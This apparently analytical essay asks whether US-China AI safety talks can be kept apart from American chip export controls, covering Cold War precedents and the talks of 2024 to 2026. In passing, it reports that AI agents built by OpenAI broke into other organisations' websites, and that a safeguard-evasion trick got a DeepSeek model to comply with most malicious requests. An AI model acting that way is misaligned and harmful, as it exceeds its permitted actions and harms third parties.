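Anthropic set out a similar strategy in its paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. *2028* argues that a neck-and-neck race would push American and Chinese developers to release models before testing them properly, and that governments might delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thought the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened the chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and that this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

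The paper includes some evidence that Chinese developers have been less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to want better testing in China, but they don't show that a longer American lead would produce it.

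A lead over China could give American developers more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American developer wants six extra months to test a new model. If its Chinese rival is eight months behind, the developer can take the six months and still release first. If the rival is only three months behind, the developer would lose its lead by waiting, so it may cut the tests short. But a second American company two months behind would put it under the same pressure, however far behind China was. Thorbecke thinks American developers do feel the most pressure from one another. The government could solve this by requiring every American company to do the tests. Anthropic may be right that a long lead over China would make the government more willing to do that, but someone would still have to decide to use the lead for safety.

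Leading in AI also doesn't protect a country from its own models. Gewirtz drew this lesson from Mythos, saying that some people in both countries had "fantasized" about becoming so dominant that safety would matter less. Two months later, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into other organisations' websites.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to an AI race increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the number of teams rather than the distance between them. But it does show that the link between competition and danger is less simple than Anthropic's two scenarios suggest.

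Anthropic also says talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US has a large advantage. In its favourable scenario, the US gains "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Like McGuire, the company therefore supports safety talks while hoping to use the US advantage to influence their outcome.

Triolo, the consultant who criticised the yard's growth, thinks this would backfire. According to the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic had not explained how closer work on safety could survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". He argued that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks "harder, not easier". Ding agrees that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, and says the damage would be greater if checks built into chips became a useful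 way to govern AI, presumably because China would have fewer American chips to check. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants Anthropic to admit that they would harm cooperation.

Gewirtz's account of the Biden years partly supports Triolo. Beijing was unenthusiastic about AI safety talks at first, partly because it resented the export controls. It later agreed to talks even though Washington had not relaxed the controls, because Beijing had decided that talking had little downside and that the world expected both countries to lead. So the controls delayed the talks but didn't prevent them.

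Events since May 2026 have been a weak test. Trump and Xi agreed in September to start an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, even though most chip controls were still in force. But Trump had allowed sales of the H200 earlier in the year, so Beijing was not facing the policy that Anthropic and McGuire wanted. The November rule on rented computing is closer to that policy, but it is too recent to show much.

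The American lead in AI may do more to make Washington willing to talk than to make Beijing cooperate. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says Trump's confidence in that lead gives him "more leeway" to approve the discussions. Bessent said in May that he doubted the two governments would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. An American president who feels secure can talk about safety without looking weak at home, whether or not Beijing feels any pressure.

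### CoCom and the nuclear talks

The Cold War seems to offer a precedent for keeping safety talks separate from technology competition. While CoCom, the Western export control body, was keeping advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, Washington and Moscow reached a long series of agreements about nuclear weapons. In 1963 they set up a crisis hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent naval incidents, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres for reducing the risk of nuclear war. None of these agreements required the US to end the embargo.

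The controls changed over time, however. Dai (2010), in *US Trade Liberalization Policy and China’s “Reform and Opening” (1969–1975)*, finds that President Nixon relaxed limits on sensitive technology for the Soviet bloc and China as part of détente, his effort to improve relations with them. CoCom's members could ask for exceptions to its rules, and according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, these rose into the thousands each year during the 1970s. One exception let an American company sell Moscow precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

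Some of this loosening was deliberate linkage, Kissinger's word for "insisting that the Soviets exercise restraint" in return for trade or technology exchanges, according to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. Under Carter, some State Department officials wanted to ease technology controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control, though the evidence for this is one interview with a former Carter official. Jennifer Lind, who wrote the CoCom study with Michael Mastanduno, describes a wider pattern. In Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), she says American leaders were often tempted to use the controls to influence Moscow on other matters, such as signing an arms control treaty. But the mood was turning against technology trade. In 1976, a Pentagon advisory board called for controls on manufacturing know-how as well as products, according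 to Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*.

The 1972 agreements are poor evidence that nuclear talks were kept separate from export controls, because Nixon was loosening the controls at the time. The 1963 and 1987 agreements are better evidence. CoCom was working reasonably well in the 1960s. In 1987 American officials were angry about Japanese and Norwegian sales of submarine machinery to the Soviet Union, yet the American and Soviet governments still agreed on the risk reduction centres. A strict embargo and nuclear talks can therefore coexist, though the record doesn't show that American officials kept them apart as a rule.

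China is also in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. As Mastanduno says in the same interview, it "can hit back", particularly through its rare earths. Moscow had no comparable way to punish the West for the embargo. Galeev and Sastry add in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that China has computer companies able to compete abroad, which the Soviet Union never had. Because Beijing can retaliate, it can force Washington to discuss the controls somewhere, even if Washington keeps them out of the AI talks.

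The two subjects were also easier to separate in the nuclear case, because negotiators could count missiles without discussing who sold computers to whom. With AI, the chips under export control are the main thing developers need to build the models under discussion. NIPP (2026), a paper on AI and arms control, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons, and that countries compete over what goes into it, such as computing power, factories and talent. It concludes that arms control methods don't fit AI because they rely on counting and capping weapons. If the two governments did try to cap AI, they would probably have to count chips.

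McGuire also points out that China's leaders have had no scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The US and the Soviet Union had achieved nothing in their nuclear talks before that crisis, he writes, and they signed their first agreements nine months after it.

The precedent applies best to modest arrangements. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the AI dialogue and incident channel with the Cold War's confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that helped rivals communicate and avoid accidental war. Neither side had to give up any power, so neither had much to trade for concessions. Washington used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, although the two superpowers were backing opposite sides. Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander want something similar from the AI talks. But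 such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under one of them.

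## Arguments that the two cannot be kept apart

Few critics of separating the chip controls from safety talks deny that American and Chinese experts can compare test methods while the controls stay in force, but they doubt that the two governments can get much further. Some argue that the controls and the talks concern the same chips. Others say that a government trying to stay as far ahead as possible can't persuade its rival to hold back, that Beijing also has a say in which issues are linked, or that Washington is refusing to make its best offer. Most of their arguments are good evidence that separation has serious drawbacks, but few critics try to show that it is impossible, which would take more evidence.

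### The same chips

Many proposals for making AI safer focus on computing power, because governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the consultant Paul Triolo describes how this idea became part of the chip controls. Supporters of "compute governance" wanted to restrict hardware to control how AI develops. He writes that they worried at first about misuse by anyone, but that the focus moved to China in 2021 and 2022.

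Some proposals serve both purposes. In April 2026 Chatham House recommended adding three measures to the export controls: thresholds on the computing power that developers may use to train powerful AI, limits on what users can ask of a model and how often, and identity checks on people who use the best systems through the cloud. These might help prevent accidents or terrorism, but Chatham House also recommended them because US adversaries would find it harder to get around all three at once.

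The writer Zilan Qian thinks Americans should at least stop using the same name for export controls and AI safety. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", says she argues that the two are different and that Americans who confuse them damage the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls, or assumed that the Chinese would support it. She quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on the position they are in.

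The author of the reply agrees that these researchers were foolish, and reconstructs their reasoning:

1. Everyone, of any nationality, wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe that could end humanity.
2. The spread of powerful AI increases that risk, and export controls slow the spread.
3. So everyone should support export controls.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who. The author still argues that the controls reduce the danger, using nuclear weapons as a model. The best outcome is for countries to stop the weapons from spreading and also cooperate on matters such as reactor safety and waste. Only stopping the spread is second best, and relying on diplomacy alone is worst. The author adds that different people can do the two jobs. The US government and the research organisation RAND work on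 export controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia AI, which have nothing to do with the controls, talk to Chinese developers about safety.

The controls may reduce a danger and still give China no reason to be grateful, so Qian and her critic could both be right about the effects. But the reply makes it harder to defend keeping the two apart. If a limit on chip sales is an AI safety measure, a Chinese official can reasonably ask to discuss it at an AI safety meeting. Washington could answer that the meeting covers only measures both countries might adopt, but it could no longer say that the controls are a different subject. Anyone who wants to maintain the separation should probably take Qian's advice about names.

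The reply also concedes that controls which hold back China's best models hamper engagement unnecessarily, since today's models seem well short of dangerous. It suggests banning all chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous work, though it expects Beijing to find this condescending. Washington has since done the opposite, restricting rentals in November 2026 while still permitting some sales.

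The argument that the export controls and the negotiations both concern chips is strongest when the negotiations are over a cap on computing power. Suppose American developers could carry out a training run of 10²⁸ operations next year, while Chinese developers, who have fewer chips, could manage 2 × 10²⁷. A joint cap of 5 × 10²⁷ would halve the largest American run and have no effect on the largest Chinese one. If the US first eased the controls enough for China to reach 10²⁸ as well, the same cap would halve the largest run on each side. Negotiators therefore couldn't agree on a cap without knowing what would happen to the controls.

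This would make separation impossible only if every worthwhile safety measure worked like that cap, and many don't. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to help decide which models carry extra duties, but it doesn't supply or withhold chips. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that authorised auditors test models before release for risks of cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. Auditors can run these tests without knowing how many chips the developer owns.

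Counting chips may also become less useful for safety. In the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants "maximum pressure" on China, worries that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs, until one could run on an ordinary computer. If he is right, governments trying to keep such a model from terrorists will have to talk mainly about testing and release, and less about chips.

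### Asking a rival for restraint

In his main argument in The Cairo Review, Triolo says he thinks American officials have come to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most mental work, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over all the others. A government that believes this will not want to slow down, since falling behind could mean losing for good, and it will fear a rival that seems close to winning. Triolo warns that this could tempt either side to attack the other's data centres, or push Beijing into moving against Taiwan, whose factories make the best American-designed chips.

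He concludes that US policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so. In his view, no set of rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies, and they won't join while Washington is trying to hold them back. He also notes that the US has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to take part in international conferences.

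"Blocked" is too strong, partly because of evidence in Triolo's own essay. Chinese researchers joined a meeting in Singapore that produced a shared list of safety research priorities in May 2025, more than two years after the first chip rules. In February 2025, a network of Chinese safety organisations introduced itself at an AI summit in Paris, where Triolo attended a closed meeting about it. He notes that no leading Chinese AI company went to Singapore and that the Chinese government's position was unclear. Some cooperation therefore seems to be happening, but without the people who hold power.

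Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a related argument to McGuire on the podcast. He said that American officials in 2022 could either have seen China as the main danger and denied it chips, or have worried most about terrorists and rogue states and recruited China to help control the spread of AI. "You kind of needed to choose," he said, because a country that the US treats as an enemy won't help it police everyone else.

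McGuire replied that Biden's officials had considered and rejected this. They thought managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than a large American lead, and they doubted Beijing would cooperate in good faith. He described the lead as the "North Star" of their policy, worth extending however far ahead the US already was.

That answer explains the policy but also gives Beijing good reason for suspicion. If no lead is large enough, nothing China does will persuade Washington to stop widening the gap, so a request for Chinese restraint will look like another way to widen it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* draws a parallel with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing to catch up rather than accept limits while it is behind.

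McGuire had a better reply, from his earlier work on nuclear arms control. The US developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to McGuire, American officials quietly cooperated with Moscow on these locks even though the two countries opposed each other on almost everything else.

The locks suited both sides because they made Soviet missiles harder for a thief or a rogue officer to fire but left the Soviet leadership able to fire them. Moscow therefore didn't need to trust American motives. Some AI measures are similar. A Chinese laboratory that protects its model from thieves still has the model and can keep improving it, while one that agrees to a six-month pause has to stop that work.

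Triolo would therefore have to show that AI has no equivalent of these locks, or that Beijing would refuse them because the offer came from a country trying to stay ahead of it. He shows neither. His argument does seem right about slowdowns, though. Leading developers had begun to call for them by September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of one. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the US and the world. The same article reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A Chinese official could easily conclude from Amodei's essay that he wanted both countries to slow down while the US stayed ahead.

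### Beijing's power to link issues

The US government can decide what its own negotiators will discuss, but not what the Chinese side complains about or whether it turns up. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, made this clear on 1 September 2021 in a video call with John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy.

Washington wanted to keep climate change apart from its disputes with China over trade, human rights and the origins of Covid-19, while Beijing thought they belonged together, according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, a Reuters story. In July 2021, Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing had told Congress that climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out" (CNN, 2021). Wang told Kerry that the Americans called climate cooperation an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become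 desert too. In return for cooperation, he wanted the US to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and to stop "containing and suppressing" it, according to CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster.

Later events only partly supported Wang's view. Kerry's visit ended with talk of more dialogue, and two months later the two governments issued a joint climate declaration at a summit in Glasgow. In August 2022, Beijing suspended the climate talks in retaliation for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It resumed them in November, after Biden met Xi in Bali. Wang was right that Beijing could link the issues whenever it chose. But the break was over Taiwan and lasted only about three months, and it ended just weeks after the US issued its first broad chip controls.

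AI safety is harder to protect from the chip dispute than climate was, because the chip controls are about AI. The Chinese government also uses much the same language about AI safety and the controls. Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi said people must always control AI but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". She connects this with the containment warning from Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account. Four months after Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry protested against the new American rule on rented chips. A spokesperson said the US had "generalized the concept of national security" and abused export controls, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Officials who believe that Washington stretches "security" to justify its chip rules will ask whether it is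 stretching "safety" as well.

In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published a week after the Geneva meeting, Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies wrote that it was "impossible to fully compartmentalise" a dialogue on AI from the wider relationship. At Geneva, the Chinese side had complained about American restrictions, and he expected the export controls to remain a sore point.

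The word "fully" matters because Harjani still saw some use in the talks. He described the controls as one of several "derailers" that the two governments would have to manage, and recommended that they next discuss human control over nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made a joint statement on that subject six months later, with the chip controls still in place. A more pessimistic commentary in China-US Focus says official AI dialogue "tends to stall" when it reaches restrictions and sanctions on technology, and suggests having unofficial experts do preparatory work first.

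Some Chinese specialists want the two governments to talk anyway. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) calls AI one of the few areas where real cooperation is still possible. Another specialist, whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China, set three conditions for the 2026 dialogue. The exchange should be mutual, it should stick to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and global rules should not be left to a small group of technological powers. None of these conditions requires Washington to lift its chip controls. But she also warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating areas such as open-source models and cloud services as security threats, and the November rule restricts cloud services.

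In September 2026 Greer, the US trade representative, said that the controls on chips and chipmaking tools were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. But China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. So if Beijing breaks off those consultations over chips, the AI dialogue could stop too, even if nobody has mentioned chips in it.

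The November rule was a small test of this. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg story, said the dispute might affect the AI talks. Two days after China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Summit promises are easy to make, and China may still retaliate.

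Beijing can suspend the talks whenever an American measure angers it, and the US can't prevent this by keeping chips off the agenda. This makes any separation between the talks and the controls unreliable, and the damage would be greatest for anything that has to work in a crisis, such as a channel for reporting AI incidents. Separation would be impossible only if Beijing refused every useful conversation for as long as the controls remained, and so far it has usually complained and then talked.

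### Mallaby's case for a trade

Mallaby used to support the chip controls and argued for them in a long Washington Post essay in January 2023. He changed his mind after an eight-day book tour of China in 2026. Friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect that nobody in China cared much about AI safety, but people there kept raising it unprompted. He first argued in the New York Times that the controls had failed and that the two countries should negotiate a safety agreement. Then, in *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk*, an interview The Wire China published in May 2026, he explained what he would be willing to trade for such an agreement.

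About 30 conversations with academics and companies, on a tour arranged by his publisher, are thin evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. Mallaby says as much himself. His Chinese translator also warned him that there was an elite conversation about safety but little willingness in the Communist Party to do anything but accelerate. However, his argument doesn't depend only on the trip:

1. Once a developer releases a powerful model that anyone can download, criminals and terrorists will get hold of it.
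2. The developer can't take it back. When hackers in Mexico used Claude and ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off, but nobody can cut off a downloaded model.
3. The US can't solve this alone, because other countries would go on using Chinese open models.
4. The chip controls have left China only about six months behind, so the US would not lose much by loosening them.
5. If loosening them would get China to join an agreement on safety, the US should consider it.

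Under the agreement he has in mind, each government would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and developers would not publish the weights. He expects other countries to accept these rules because none of them has its own full set of AI technology. His precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still have civilian nuclear power.

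Mallaby would not lift the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain, though he calls them an "act of aggression" and thinks they can't help those talks. His disagreement with Biden's officials is fairly narrow. They said the controls were not negotiable, while he told The Wire China that loosening them in return for a safety pact "would be a trade worth considering".

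One Chinese chief executive had told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer his company could keep its models open. The interviewer, Eliot Chen, asked Mallaby why an agreement was necessary if China was going to restrict its best models for its own reasons. Mallaby answered that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but still let an open version go abroad, where it would disrupt Western computer systems. Most of the victims would then be abroad, as with fentanyl, and offering China something in return might get it to act when self-interest alone would not.

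McGuire rejects offering China anything in return for its help, because he thinks its own interest in preventing AI-made bioweapons is reason enough to cooperate. His argument is less convincing for hacking tools, because criminals can aim them at one country's systems and not another's. Mallaby's trade therefore makes the most sense for cyberattacks.

He and McGuire also disagree about what the US would be giving up. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as good as Nvidia's, and on Huawei's own plans its best chip two years later would be a seventeenth as good. McGuire thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time unless the US supplied it. On these figures, the controls will do more in the future than they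 have done so far, so six months understates their value.

If the controls matter as little as Mallaby thinks, China also has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. He could answer that Chinese businesses would gain more from extra chips than the US would lose from a slightly shorter lead. But Beijing has been holding back H200 chips that Washington already allows, so it doesn't seem desperate to buy. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, adds that Xi's drive for technological self-reliance began before the chip controls. If so, he would probably continue it after they ended. Beijing might well want Nvidia's newest chips more than the H200, but selling it those would also lose the US most of its lead.

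Mallaby also reports an objection about drafting the agreement from Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who knows the nuclear treaty well. Goldsmith told him that it is harder for a treaty on AI to define what it forbids, because the same model can serve harmless and harmful purposes, whereas a nuclear weapon looks fundamentally different from a civilian reactor. McGuire also pointed out that China didn't join the nuclear treaty until 1992, 24 years after other countries signed it. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), thinks that a grand bargain to end the AI competition would be "neither realistic nor desirable". Mallaby's proposed agreement to end open release is smaller than that, but it would still be far more ambitious than the talks about extreme risks that Singer wants.

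Even if these problems had answers, Mallaby would have shown only that the US is passing up a good trade. The two would be inseparable only if nothing but chips could bring China to agree, and he doesn't claim that. The US could offer restraint of its own, or access to American customers. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash use Chinese models, and that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He suggests that Washington require cloud companies and download sites to check that a foreign open model has passed safety tests before hosting it. Chinese developers who wanted American users would then have a reason to test their models, regardless of the chip controls.

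MacCarthy's plan wouldn't give Mallaby what he wants, because users could still strip an open model's safeguards after it passed the tests. MacCarthy also reported in July 2026 that China was already moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. If China follows through, including for models that Chinese companies release abroad, the US will get most of what Mallaby wants without having to trade anything for it.

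### Trading the controls or easing them first

Triolo and Mallaby both think the chip controls get in the way of safety, but Mallaby would keep them until China agreed to something in return. Triolo wants talks with Beijing to include "confidence building measures" and suggests reducing controls on some technology, such as the chips used to run finished models, but he doesn't name anything China should do in exchange. He doesn't call for abolishing the controls, and in early 2026 he still described export controls as an important tool.

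The US would find it hard to follow both men's advice. If it eased the controls on some chips to build confidence, it would have less left to offer for Mallaby's agreement. Keeping those controls to trade for the agreement would confirm that they were leverage, and Beijing would have less reason to see any later easing as a sign of goodwill.

They disagree even more about what a safety agreement should contain. Mallaby wants to end the open release of powerful models, and this is the concession he would most like to get from China in return. Triolo would rather China didn't make it. He thinks the whole industry should eventually publish its models' weights, because secrecy makes it harder for each government to know how close the other is to AGI, which makes a dangerous misjudgement more likely.

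Only Mallaby's proposal would break the rule that the controls are not negotiable. Biden's officials always kept the right to revise a control on their own judgement, so they could have relaxed the limits on some chips, as Triolo suggests, without asking for anything in return. They could have taken Qian's advice without changing the controls at all.

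## AI safety talks held on separate tracks, 2024 to 2026

The US and China have discussed AI safety several times since 2024 while most of the chip controls stayed in force. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi talked about AI in Lima that November. After an eighteen-month gap, Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026, and meetings in New York, Washington and Shenzhen followed. These meetings are the best available test of whether safety talks can be kept separate from the controls, but not a demanding one, since neither government has yet promised anything that would require a large sacrifice. Separation would clearly fail if Beijing refused to discuss safety until Washington eased the controls, or broke off the talks when Washington tightened them. According to some American accounts, Chinese officials came close to refusing in Geneva. Beijing continued the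 talks in November 2026 despite having a good excuse to break them off.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The Geneva meeting resulted from the Woodside summit of November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious there about wanting a direct line for AI emergencies, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, May 2026).

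White House officials explained their plans to reporters four days before the meeting. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* reports that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, especially the most advanced systems, and on its role in military and national security matters. They were not seeking any "particular deliverables" and had already ruled out negotiating over technology protection. One official said the US was also competing with China "to shape the rules of the road".

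Chhabra and Center, both technology officials, led the American team, which came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. According to the White House, the Chinese team came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Its leader, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His job covered relations with the US in general, so it included export controls as much as AI risk. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the meeting's failure on the make-up of the delegations, and want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

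Each government published its own summary, and the Associated Press compared them the next day. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without explaining what misuse they meant. The Chinese foreign ministry posted its summary on WeChat, and Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. The ministry said that China wanted the United Nations to lead on governing AI and had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in the field. ("Suppression" would be a closer translation than "pressure".) Neither summary mentions chips by name, but "restrictions and pressure" presumably covered the chip controls and Biden's limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

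Four people who attended later gave the Los Angeles Times a bleaker account. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese side quickly dashed. The Chinese, they said, treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The Korea Times reports that former Biden officials have gone further, saying the Chinese tied progress on safety to the US unwinding the controls.

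If China only complained about chips at the safety meeting, it wasted some of the meeting, but the two tracks could still stay separate, as they did through Sullivan's long arguments with Chinese officials in Beijing. If China made safety conditional on chips, separation failed at the first attempt, in the way its critics predict. The evidence for a condition comes from one side, and from officials whose dialogue had produced little. The Chinese summary contains no condition and ends with both governments promising to carry out what their leaders had agreed, though Beijing would have had little reason to publish a condition.

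Sullivan's explanation is about suspicion more than bargaining. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, so the risks of losing control of it seemed abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as they claimed. If Sullivan is right, easing the chip controls might not have helped much in 2024, because Beijing did not yet see much benefit in the talks. The indifference may have been partly a negotiating position if Remler is right, possibly meant to get the controls eased.

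There doesn't seem to have been a second meeting. In a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review, Thorbecke described a "two-year halt" in official engagement on AI safety. The export controls may not have ended the talks, since a presidential election took place six months after Geneva and the next administration had little interest in continuing them.

### Lima, November 2024

Before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before.

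The statement is narrower than some later descriptions of it. It requires that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Los Angeles Times called it an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. Command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders, and a government could use AI throughout those systems while still leaving the decision to a person.

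No chip concession seems to have accompanied it. Xi alluded to "small yard, high fence" in his opening remarks and objected to the export controls, which Biden defended. According to the White House's published briefing, Sullivan said the administration would support the policy until its last day and urge its successors to continue it. BIS tightened the controls again the following month, which suggests there was no secret promise to relax them. Biden was also poorly placed to make such a trade, since he had only about two months left to deliver on it.

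The US and Chinese governments reached an agreement about AI in the same meeting where they openly disagreed about chips. The agreement required very little of them, though. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the two countries needed to "start somewhere". In his January 2026 essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan 2026), he acknowledged that the statement might sound like low-hanging fruit.

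There is a little evidence that China's position had changed. A reporter at the Lima briefing noted that China had recently declined to sign a declaration on AI and nuclear launches from a conference in Seoul. Asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. If China did change its position, it did so in a year when the US made no concession on chips. But China may have already accepted the principle and declined to sign the Seoul text, which many countries had drafted, because it preferred to deal with Washington directly.

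### The gap, and the agreement in Beijing

Sullivan says he told Trump's incoming officials that they should continue the dialogue, but that they had a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and didn't seem interested. The long gap in talks that followed was therefore at least partly Washington's choice, and critics of the separate tracks can't simply count it as a Chinese protest against the chip controls.

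The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both the US and Chinese governments, and that they had quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. At the time, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. But the two governments agreed at the summit to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow.

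The sociologist Junmin Wang found the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments. The AI talks took four months to arrange. Triolo expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

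Washington tightened the controls during those months, but China did not cancel the AI talks, and preparations for them continued. In early June the Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the US of abusing export controls and demanded that it drop its "discriminatory measures".

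### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He also wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

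Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools were not part of the AI discussion. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. In public, Li said only that the talks had been "not bad", and China did not say at first whether it accepted the US proposal for an alert system.

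It accepted within days. Trump and Xi met at the White House that week and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also established a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. The Chinese foreign ministry included the dialogue in its own list of eight results and did not mention export controls.

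According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China while the US was ahead. So the agreement did not require the US to give up its lead or its chip controls.

Compared with Geneva, this looks like a success for keeping AI safety talks separate from export controls. Chinese officials discussed AI risks and, as far as anyone has reported, did not demand chips in return. Kyle Chan of Brookings found the silence "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden.

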